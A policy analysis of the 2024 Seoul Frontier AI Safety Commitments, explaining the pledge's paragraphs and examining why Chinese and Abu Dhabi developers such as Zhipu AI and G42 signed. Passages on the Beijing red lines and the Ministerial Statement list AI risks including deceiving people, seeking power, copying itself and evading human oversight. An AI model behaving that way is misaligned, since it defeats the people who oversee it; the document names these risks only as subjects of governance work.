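# Chinese and Gulf AI developers and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

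## What the Seoul commitments ask of a company, and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by developers of advanced artificial intelligence. Each signatory promises to measure the severe risks of its models, set a limit in advance on how much risk it will accept, and hold back any model whose risk it cannot bring under that limit. It also promises to publish its plan for doing so. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen signatories. Nine were American, one was Chinese (Zhipu AI), and two were from Abu Dhabi (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute).

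Those three names were a large part of why the announcement was news. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, mentioned Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute ahead of the alphabetical list, and quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak calling it "a world first" for companies from so many parts of the globe to accept the same commitments. How much it matters that they all signed depends first on what they promised.

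### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, Britain brought 28 countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the European Union to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and contain dangerous capabilities. At the follow-up meeting in Seoul six months later, companies made their own promises on the same subject.

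Calling the Seoul commitments a Western initiative is only roughly right. South Korea hosted the summit and co-chaired it with the United Kingdom, and two Korean companies signed the commitments. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak led a virtual session for heads of government on the first day, and the two countries' technology ministers, Lee Jong-Ho and Michelle Donelan, led the ministers' session on the second.

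*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that the commitments drew on safety frameworks that three Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted. Such a framework lists the dangerous abilities a model might acquire, the tests the company will run for them, and the safeguards it will add if a test finds one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compares the Seoul commitments with frameworks of this kind and finds that the commitments contain all the core elements.

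*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a group of Korean and global technology companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the same summit. Despite its similar name, the pledge is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The pledge is about a thousand words long. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It opens with a promise that each organisation will publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. This is the only promise with a deadline, and several signatories had not met it by the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs follow this opening promise, grouped under three headings called outcomes.

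Outcome 1, which takes up most of the text, covers risk management. Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks across its whole life, including before release. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and monitors how close each model is to them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples. It should also take advice on them from "trusted actors", including home governments.

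Under Paragraph III, the company explains how it will choose and apply mitigations, the safeguards that keep a model within the thresholds. Two examples in the text are changing how the model behaves and guarding its weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy can run.

Under paragraph IV, the company sets out in advance what it will do if a model still reaches a threshold. It continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under paragraph V, it keeps investing in its ability to carry out all of these commitments.

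Outcome 2 covers accountability. Under its only paragraph, VI, the company assigns people, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. Outcome 3 covers openness. Under paragraph VII, the company tells the public how it is implementing the commitments, and under paragraph VIII, it explains what part outsiders play in assessing its models and its framework.

Signatories also affirmed a list of current good practices, similar to the commitments the White House obtained from American companies in 2023. The list includes red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

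The definitions at the end of the text limit the commitments to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. A threshold can be based on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The text gives no figures and no list of dangers that every company must cover, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

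### A model that nears the line

Tarn, an invented developer, has signed the commitments and is training its largest model yet. Under the biological threshold in its framework, Tarn would regard the risk as intolerable if the model could guide someone with an ordinary science degree and no laboratory experience through making a known pathogen. The framework states this threshold, explains why Tarn chose it, and illustrates it with a scenario because Paragraph II of the commitments asks for all three.

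Halfway through training, Tarn gives the model a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and it does uncomfortably well. Tarn did not have to test the model this early. Paragraph I always calls for an assessment before release, but calls for assessment before and during training only "as appropriate", so a less curious developer could have waited until training was over.

The score is a warning but not yet a breach. Under paragraph II, Tarn must track how close the model is to a breach. Under paragraph III, it applies the safeguards in its framework. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and tightens security around the weights so that nobody can steal an unguarded copy.

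Without those safeguards, the model would exceed the threshold by the end of training, so whether Tarn can proceed depends on how well they work. Tarn's testers report that the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, though a patient attacker still occasionally gets through. Under paragraph IV, Tarn decides whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. If it decides the risk is too high, and no further safeguard helps, it may not release the model or continue developing it.

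Paragraphs V to VIII also apply. Someone at Tarn should already be responsible for this decision and have the staff to make it properly (paragraph VI). The company should keep checking that the filter works and pay for better tests (paragraph V). It should publish what it found, except anything that would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and share a fuller version with trusted bodies such as its home government, again "as appropriate" (paragraph VII). It should also explain how outsiders took part in the assessment, "if at all", so it could comply by saying that they took no part (paragraph VIII).

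Two complications show how much discretion the commitments leave companies. Suppose Tarn wants to release the model with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it, as Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute have done with some of their models. The download would not include the filter, which runs on Tarn's own servers, and users could train the refusals away. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider the context of deployment, so a careful Tarn would assess the model as though it had no safeguards and would withhold the weights. But the commitments have no clause on open release, and they mention weights only in connection with protecting unreleased ones from theft.

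Under the commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they announce the change and give their reasons. If Tarn raised its biological threshold in the same week its model crossed it, Tarn would have to explain the change in public, but it would not obviously have broken the pledge.

### What holds a signatory to its word

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise not to deploy as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure. The promise is strong on paper, but the company under that pressure also writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. The promise therefore constrains a signatory somewhat if its threshold is precise, but may constrain it very little if the threshold is vague.

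The rest of the commitments use softer wording in places. "As appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying early testing, the use of internal and external evaluations, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential information. Some duties are also worded with the weaker "should" rather than "will", including getting outside advice on thresholds and explaining how the company arrived at them.

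The commitments are one of many sets of voluntary promises about AI, not a treaty or a contract. They provide for no inspector, no schedule of reports after the first framework, no procedure for removing a company from the list, and no penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups them with the White House commitments of 2023, the G7's code of conduct and Canada's code for generative AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts them among the "voluntary outcomes" of the summits.

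Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said in the British press release that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also welcomed it and expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The best case for a promise without enforcement is probably that once a company has put a standard in writing, journalists, researchers and governments can check its conduct against that standard.

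There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary promises. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute access. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

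*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks that companies published after Seoul against 65 criteria. It found much of the language too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

### Companies and governments on separate lists

The Seoul commitments are promises by companies, and no government is a party to them. Britain and South Korea secured and announced them, but a company could sign regardless of what its government thought of the summit. Governments had separate documents to agree to. The table lists the sixteen original signatories alongside what their home governments did.

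| Home country | Signatories of the Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | Yes |
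| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No |

The company list has since grown to twenty. MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows an update on that date.

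The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both government texts. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and in it they only "note" the companies' commitments. The European Union and twenty-seven countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, agreed to the longer Ministerial Statement a day later.

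China is not among the 27 signatories, as the law firm Freshfields states in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that representatives of China's government, universities, civil society and leading companies attended in person, and that China took part in the ministers' discussion of safety. It does not list China as a signatory and gives no reason for the absence. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that China signed the statement at the next summit, in Paris.

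The missing signature has a small consequence for Zhipu AI. In the Ministerial Statement, governments recognised that a model could pose severe risks by giving non-state actors meaningful help towards chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also set out to work with companies on where to set the thresholds for such risks.

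Under paragraph II of the company commitments, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute can arguably refer to the Ministerial Statement, although it is a political text, not a treaty. Zhipu AI can refer to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments expressed general concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity, and to the older treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, which China has joined.

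### The three organisations in May 2024

G42 is a private holding company, founded in 2018, that runs data centres and sells AI and cloud services to governments and industry. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. The state investor Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake had both bought stakes, and Microsoft, which also signed the Seoul commitments, was becoming a part-owner too. Five weeks before the summit, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, was to join G42's board, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

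G42's best-known model was Jais, an Arabic and English language model from August 2023, which it built with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chip company Cerebras. Jais had a strong reputation for its Arabic, but G42 probably mattered more to Emirati AI for its data centres and foreign partners than for any model.

The Technology Innovation Institute is a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government, not a company. It was founded in 2020 as the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. Its Falcon models made the UAE known for open-weight AI. *Falcon Ascends* recounts that in 2023 Falcon narrowly passed Meta's LLaMA to lead a widely watched Hugging Face ranking of open models.

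Falcon 2, the Technology Innovation Institute's newest release as of May 2024, had 11 billion parameters and could run on a single graphics processor. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches new versions of open source AI model* gives its benchmark score as 64.28, level with the 64.29 of Google's small open model Gemma 7B. That was respectable for its size, but Falcon 2 was far from the most advanced models of the day. On a strict reading of the definition of frontier AI, neither Falcon 2 nor Jais fell under the commitments, so the two Abu Dhabi signatories' promises were mostly about models they might build later.

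Zhipu AI, which has used the name Z.ai abroad since July 2025, had a better claim to be a frontier developer. A team from Tsinghua University, including the computer science professor Tang Jie and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, founded the company in Beijing in 2019. It developed the large language model GLM-130B with the university in 2022 and released a new generation of models in January 2024, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Raises USD412 Million in Latest Fundraiser*.

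Its backers by then included Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. City and provincial investors became more prominent later, and none of the big technology groups gained control. Tang and the chairman, Liu Debing, together held 36.96% of the votes before a Shanghai state investment in 2025, according to filings cited in *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*, Global Neighbours' reprint of a report by the business publication Caixin.

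In June 2024 Turing Post, an AI newsletter, valued Zhipu AI at $2.5 billion and listed it with Moonshot AI, Baichuan and MiniMax as one of China's four "AI tigers", the start-ups that investors saw as the country's answer to OpenAI. Zhipu was the oldest of the group, but it was far smaller than Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, which were all building their own large language models in May 2024. None of these four larger companies signed the Seoul commitments.

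## Why Zhipu AI signed, and why two other Chinese start-ups followed

Zhipu has said very little about why it signed. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave the British government a short quotation for the press release and mentioned the pledge at a conference in Beijing a few weeks later. No one involved appears to have described how the company made the decision.

The reasons a company gives publicly for signing may or may not be sincere. Minutes, internal correspondence, or an interview in which a participant explains the choice would be stronger evidence, but none seems to be public for Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI. Most explanations therefore rest on incentives. One might argue, for example, that Zhipu signed because it wanted to attract foreign investors. Such an argument is weak until someone checks it against companies that had the same incentive and did not sign.

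The most likely explanation, which is an inference, is that Zhipu's leaders already knew people in the international AI safety effort. Accepting the request to sign required little of the company and placed a small start-up alongside OpenAI and Google.

### What Zhang Peng said

In the UK government's press release, Zhang says that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) could transform many aspects of life and brings "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". Zhang wants safety measures that align AI with human values. In the quoted remarks, Zhang does not mention thresholds, safety frameworks or holding back a model, and the remarks would have suited almost any event on AI safety. In the same press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju links the commitments to a framework OpenAI already had.

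The stated reason for signing, a sense of responsibility, does not by itself explain the decision, because other Chinese executives expressed at least as much concern and their companies did not sign. In June 2024 the heads of four Chinese start-ups discussed safety at the conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year by a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports that Zhang highlighted Zhipu's part in the Seoul commitments. The head of Baichuan, which had not signed, compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. The head of Moonshot AI, which had not signed either, raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions".

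Zhang's remark at that conference is the closest thing on record to a Chinese-language statement about the pledge, although Concordia AI gives only an English summary of it. The remark counts against a cynical reading that Zhipu signed for a foreign audience and kept quiet about it at home.

### Whom the drafters asked

Scott Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the people who created the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. They had realised that a pledge on frontier AI would be of limited use without companies from the second-largest AI power. Only Zhipu signed, though Singer writes that the others' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest".

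Singer does not say which companies the drafters asked, how many there were or how they answered, which makes it harder to explain why Zhipu signed. If the drafters asked a dozen companies, Zhipu was the exception, and something particular to Zhipu should explain its decision. If they asked three or four whose executives they had already met, their choice of whom to ask explains much of it.

### Tsinghua and the Beijing red lines

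There is good evidence that Zhang was already in touch with people working on international AI safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss extreme risks, held their second meeting, in Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, ten weeks before Seoul. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, British government officials and Zhang Peng.

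The statement named five red lines that AI development should not cross:

- copying or improving itself without human involvement
- seeking power
- helping to build weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

The statement called for governments to register large training runs and for developers to spend more than a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Concordia AI considered Zhang's signature notable because Zhang had not previously expressed major concern about frontier risks, but it also pointed out that the statement did not commit Zhipu to any concrete measure.

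Tsinghua University is the obvious link. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, and two of the four scientists who convened the first dialogue, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are professors there. The signatory list on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also includes Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. The British press release later quoted Ya-Qin Zhang welcoming commitments from "a diverse group of Chinese, American and international firms", although Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among them.

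Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, also cited the red lines in the ministers' session in Seoul. He proposed that countries agree on red lines, test for early warnings and prepare responses for when a model approaches one. The company pledge follows much the same sequence.

Zhipu's people were involved in contact of this kind both before and after Seoul, as one would expect if it led to the signature. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, signed the next statement, in Venice in September 2024. It called on developers to give stronger assurances that their models were safe.

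But contacts explain ByteDance's case less well. Its head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing statement alongside Zhang, yet the company did not join the Seoul commitments. Perhaps Zhang could commit his company because he ran it, while Li ran only a department. This is a guess, and ByteDance may never have been invited. A Tsinghua education is not a sufficient explanation either, since the founders of Moonshot and Baichuan also studied there and their companies did not sign.

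So the dialogues probably explain how Zhipu came to hear of the pledge and take it seriously. They may also explain why the drafters thought of Zhipu. We can't tell from the signatures whether Zhang signed out of conviction.

### Foreign money and foreign customers

On 31 May 2024, ten days after the announcement in Seoul, Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* reported that Prosperity7 Ventures had joined a round valuing Zhipu at about $3 billion. Prosperity7 belongs to the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and was the first known foreign investor in a major Chinese developer of generative AI.

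Zhipu's talks with foreign investors gave it a reason to look trustworthy abroad, and a pledge beside Microsoft and Google would have helped. That this influenced its decision to sign is only an inference from the timing, however, and what little is known about the investor's thinking suggests other priorities. Asia Financial, summarising a Financial Times report, describes Prosperity7 as a minority investor and, citing someone close to the fund, attributes the deal to a Saudi wish to stop "Silicon Valley dominating this industry". An investor looking for an alternative to American AI had no obvious need for Zhipu to adopt promises modelled on American companies' safety frameworks.

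If this explanation were right, Chinese companies with more foreign investors would also have been keener to sign, but Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in New York, did not. As for customers, Singer describes Zhipu as third in selling language models to businesses, but only within China. Foreign money may have made the pledge more attractive to Zhipu, but there is no evidence that it did more than that.

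### A prominent place at a low price

Prestige is a more plausible motive. The British press release said that the sixteen signatories "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". Such flattery was routine for OpenAI, but it gave Zhipu, a five-year-old start-up much smaller than Alibaba or Tencent, the British government's endorsement as China's representative at the frontier.

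Zhipu was seeking recognition from foreign researchers that same month. On 9 May, an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, presented the company's ChatGLM model as an open alternative to ChatGPT. The talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, was also due to discuss AGI's risks, according to ICLR's abstract. The invitation is evidence that Zhipu was building an international reputation, but not that it signed the pledge for that purpose.

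If Zhipu signed for prestige, it should have publicised the pledge, and smaller companies should have been more willing to sign than famous ones. Zhang did publicise it in June, and all three Chinese companies that have signed are start-ups rather than technology giants. This suggests that prestige was a motive, though the pattern rests on only three companies. Moonshot and Baichuan would presumably have gained the same prestige by signing in May 2024, and it is not known whether anyone offered them the chance.

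Signing imposed little burden, because nobody enforces the pledge and signatories may revise their approach. The testing promises made around the Bletchley summit had apparently been little trouble for other companies.

Yet Zhipu's signature cannot be explained only by how easy the commitments were to make. Every Chinese company that the drafters approached was offered the same text with the same lack of enforcement, and all but one declined or let the opportunity pass. Either the promise was a greater burden for them than it appears, or they saw less to gain. The light burden does help explain why Zhipu could sign before it had a safety framework or much certainty about what it would put in one.

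### What Beijing thought

No Chinese official is on record as having approved Zhipu's signature, but there are reasons to think the government did not mind. China had endorsed the summit process six months earlier, when a vice minister of science and technology attended Bletchley and China signed the declaration there (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #4*). The organisers of the March dialogue say that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". Zhipu also depended on official goodwill, so it would have been foolish to sign a document announced by a foreign government if it expected its own to object. It had already raised money from the state-backed National Social Security Fund, according to Zawya's *Aramco Ventures unit invests in $400mln funding round of China's Zhipu AI*, and Bloomberg described Beijing as backing Zhipu's and Baidu's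 efforts to build a Chinese rival to ChatGPT.

The Chinese government itself was less enthusiastic in Seoul. A Reuters report in The Hindu quoted a South Korean official as saying that China would skip the virtual leaders' session and attend only the ministers' meeting, and China did not sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu's signature, though, did not commit the Chinese state to anything.

Quiet approval from Beijing is better understood as a condition that allowed Zhipu to sign than as a reason for signing, since approval would presumably have covered Alibaba and Baidu as well, neither of which signed. Zhipu suffered no visible penalty and felt free to mention the pledge at home, which is consistent with approval but equally consistent with no senior official having given the matter any thought. Nobody has produced evidence for the stronger suggestion that Beijing preferred a single small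 company to sign, so that China had a presence on the list without committing its largest developers, although this would fit the facts.

### Why the larger companies stayed out

Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance have not said why they did not sign, so any explanation is conjecture. Singer makes the best-informed suggestions, in a comparison of the Seoul text with the pledge that Chinese industry wrote for itself in December 2024.

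Red lines, or limits that might stop a company from releasing a model, may have discouraged some companies from signing. Singer points out that the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic years had left lasting economic worries. Such limits could look too restrictive. Alibaba, a main target of the crackdown, would have had particular reason to be cautious about volunteering for a limit that its own government had not asked for.

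Singer also suggests that large companies may have preferred to wait for a Chinese pledge. In Chinese policy, an idea lasts longer if it has traceable Chinese roots, and China often issues its own version before joining an international one. It launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. When a Chinese pledge appeared in December, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent all signed it.

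These companies signed the December pledge, so it is hard to argue that they objected to safety promises in general. But their signatures do not show which feature of the Seoul commitments had deterred them. The December pledge was Chinese and put much less weight on thresholds, so it would have been easier to sign for a company that disliked either foreign documents or strict limits.

Timing may also have played a part. The drafters approached companies shortly before the summit, and a founder-led start-up can agree to a thousand words of text faster than a conglomerate with several layers of lawyers and government-relations staff. This would explain why the conglomerates did not sign in May 2024, but not why they have still not joined in the years since, when the list has been open to additions.

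Alibaba and Tencent, incidentally, own stakes in both Zhipu and MiniMax. There is no sign that either tried to keep the start-ups from signing.

### The Entity List

Eight months after the summit, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not freely sell to. The department announced the decision on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it took effect the next day. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), adds eleven Chinese companies: Zhipu, nine related firms, and a separate company that develops lithography technology for making chips. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to American export controls, and officials refuse applications by default.

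The stated reason for listing Zhipu and its related firms was that they advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The rule does not specify a project, customer or model. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments adds names to the list by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote.

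Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with being added to the US export control entity list, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed in Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity list* (2025). The company also said the listing would not do much harm because it had all the core technology it needed. In the same reply, reported in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, it claimed to have always promoted AI with the highest safety standards. That is about as close as the record comes to showing Zhipu using its safety reputation to defend itself, but because the reply came after the listing, it is poor evidence of what the company wanted in May 2024.

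If Zhipu signed in the hope of protection from Washington, it did not get it, and was never very likely to. The Seoul commitments cover how a company controls severe risks from its own models. They do not restrict whom it works for, so a developer could keep all of them while helping its country's armed forces. The American committee was asking about military ties, and a safety framework would not have addressed its questions. Zhipu had also made its promise at the invitation of Britain and South Korea, neither of which has a vote on the Entity List.

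The listing also shows that Zhipu's ties to the state could hurt it as well as help it. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) calls the company's closeness to the Chinese government "double-edged" and predicts damage to business confidence and to cooperation abroad. The connections that made it safe for Zhipu to sign a foreign pledge may have contributed to American officials' suspicion. Zhipu remained on the British list of signatories.

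### MiniMax and 01.AI, February 2025

Three weeks after the Entity List decision, two more Chinese start-ups quietly joined the commitments. The British government added them to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The technology ministry did not respond to questions from MLex (2025), and neither company appears to have given a reason for joining.

MiniMax makes models that handle text, sound and video, along with chatbots that play characters. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models. No one from either company appears on the signatory lists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the personal contacts that help explain Zhipu's decision do not obviously explain theirs.

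Domestic politics had changed since May, and by February a Chinese company that signed an international safety pledge was acting in line with its government. In July 2024 a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. In December MiniMax and 01.AI were among the 17 companies that signed the domestic pledge. In January Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI needed working brakes before anyone could accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that China sent another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris as President Xi Jinping's special representative, a far more senior envoy than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley.

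The other 14 companies on the domestic list had the same political cover but did not join the Seoul commitments. They included DeepSeek, whose latest model had made it world-famous a few weeks earlier. MiniMax may have joined for commercial reasons. The brokerage KGI (2026) describes it as expanding overseas through its companion app, Talkie, and earning a high proportion of its revenue abroad. A company that depends on foreign users has more to gain from a recognised safety pledge than one that sells mainly to Chinese businesses. However, KGI was writing in July 2026, and about revenue rather than motives. The explanation for 01.AI is weaker still and rests only on Lee's long familiarity with American technology companies.

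Protection from Washington seems a weak motive for either company, since both had just seen that signing did not protect Zhipu. But it was clearer than ever that signing demanded little. The promised safety framework was due by the Paris summit, and the two companies signed with only a weekend left to write one.

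## Why G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed

The two Abu Dhabi signatories were in very different positions. G42 needed American chips and partners to grow. In early 2024 it was trying to convince Washington that it had broken with China, and a public promise about safety suited that effort. The Technology Innovation Institute was best known for giving away its Falcon models, which was in some tension with a promise that might one day require it to withhold a model.

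Neither organisation appears to have published its reasons for signing, so they have to be inferred from circumstances, as Zhipu's do. G42's circumstances suggest that it signed mainly to look like a reliable partner for American companies, and that signing did little to get it chips, which depended on binding terms, the company's ownership and, later, a war.

### What they said on the day

Both organisations gave the UK government a quotation for its press release. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, said the company was "proud to join this coalition" and was committing to "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Evtimov added that this would protect G42's technology as well as benefit humanity. These remarks are closer to the text of the commitments than Zhang Peng's, since signatories mostly promise frameworks and governance. But like Zhang, Evtimov did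 not mention thresholds or holding back a model.

Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, wanted to keep "trustworthiness and safety at the core" of the technology's development. Aaraj described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models" and was delighted to join "the other global AI players here in Seoul".

Evtimov spoke of a coalition and Aaraj of global players, so both were evidently pleased to be associated with the other signatories. This is weak evidence of a motive for signing, because people say such things in most press releases.

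### G42 chooses a side

G42's trouble in Washington began before the summit. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on its ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, a telecommunications group under American sanctions. G42 denied the report, but within weeks its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware. According to Al-Monitor (2023), the purpose was to keep access to American chips. Peng Xiao said that if G42 wanted closer relations with American partners, "we simply cannot do much more" with Chinese ones. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) described this as an Emirati company picking a side in the technology war between the United States and China.

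American officials had strong leverage over G42. Companies in the UAE and some other countries then needed an American licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, so the Commerce Department could delay G42's data centres by not approving an application.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, the blacklist that Zhipu would join a year later. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that G42 had relationships with Huawei and the genomics company BGI, and that Peng Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies supporting China's armed forces. It also warned that doing business with G42 exposed Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI to intellectual property theft.

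These complaints were about where American technology might end up. Nobody was accusing G42 of building a dangerous model.

By February, G42 had sold all its previous investments in China and no longer needed a physical presence there, according to Peng Xiao. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) adds that the company promised to invest in important Western markets to ease American concerns. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, identifies the seller as 42XFund, G42's $10 billion technology fund. It says the withdrawal began after talks between the US and UAE governments, during which Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, visited Washington and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Abu Dhabi.

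So G42 had already done something expensive to win American trust three months before Seoul.

### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment followed in April. Under the deal, G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Microsoft, 2024). This mattered for security as well as business, because an American company would now run systems G42 depended on.

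Microsoft's investment in G42 came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, which developed it "in close consultation" with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft calls it binding and the first of its kind. The companies agreed to follow good practice in developing and deploying AI securely, and to comply with laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (PR Newswire, 2024), their joint press release, presents the agreement as a commitment to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security".

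G42 had made a contractual promise about AI safety five weeks before it signed the Seoul commitments, which helps explain why it signed so readily. It had just advertised its high safety standards and would have looked odd refusing a voluntary pledge on the same subject, especially one that its new shareholder was signing. But the earlier promise also makes the Seoul pledge look like a small addition to what G42 had already accepted.

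American reactions after the summit fit that view. In June, Fortune (2024) reported that the White House had explained the Microsoft deal as a way to push Huawei out of G42. The pledge had evidently not reassured the chairmen of two House committees, who asked for a classified briefing on 11 July, seven weeks after Seoul, because they "remain concerned" about protections for sensitive technology, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

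### How a pledge could help with chips

There is still a reasonable argument that G42 expected some benefit. It runs roughly as follows.

An official deciding on a chip licence has to judge things that are hard to observe, such as where the hardware will go and whether the buyer's staff will guard it, so the decision depends partly on whether the official trusts the company. A public pledge gives the official a standard to hold the company to, and the company knows that breaking the pledge would embarrass its partners as well as itself.

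Seoul signatories promise to protect the weights of their unreleased models from hackers and disloyal insiders. If G42 built that protection for its own models, it would have much of what it needed to protect an American customer's models in its data centres.

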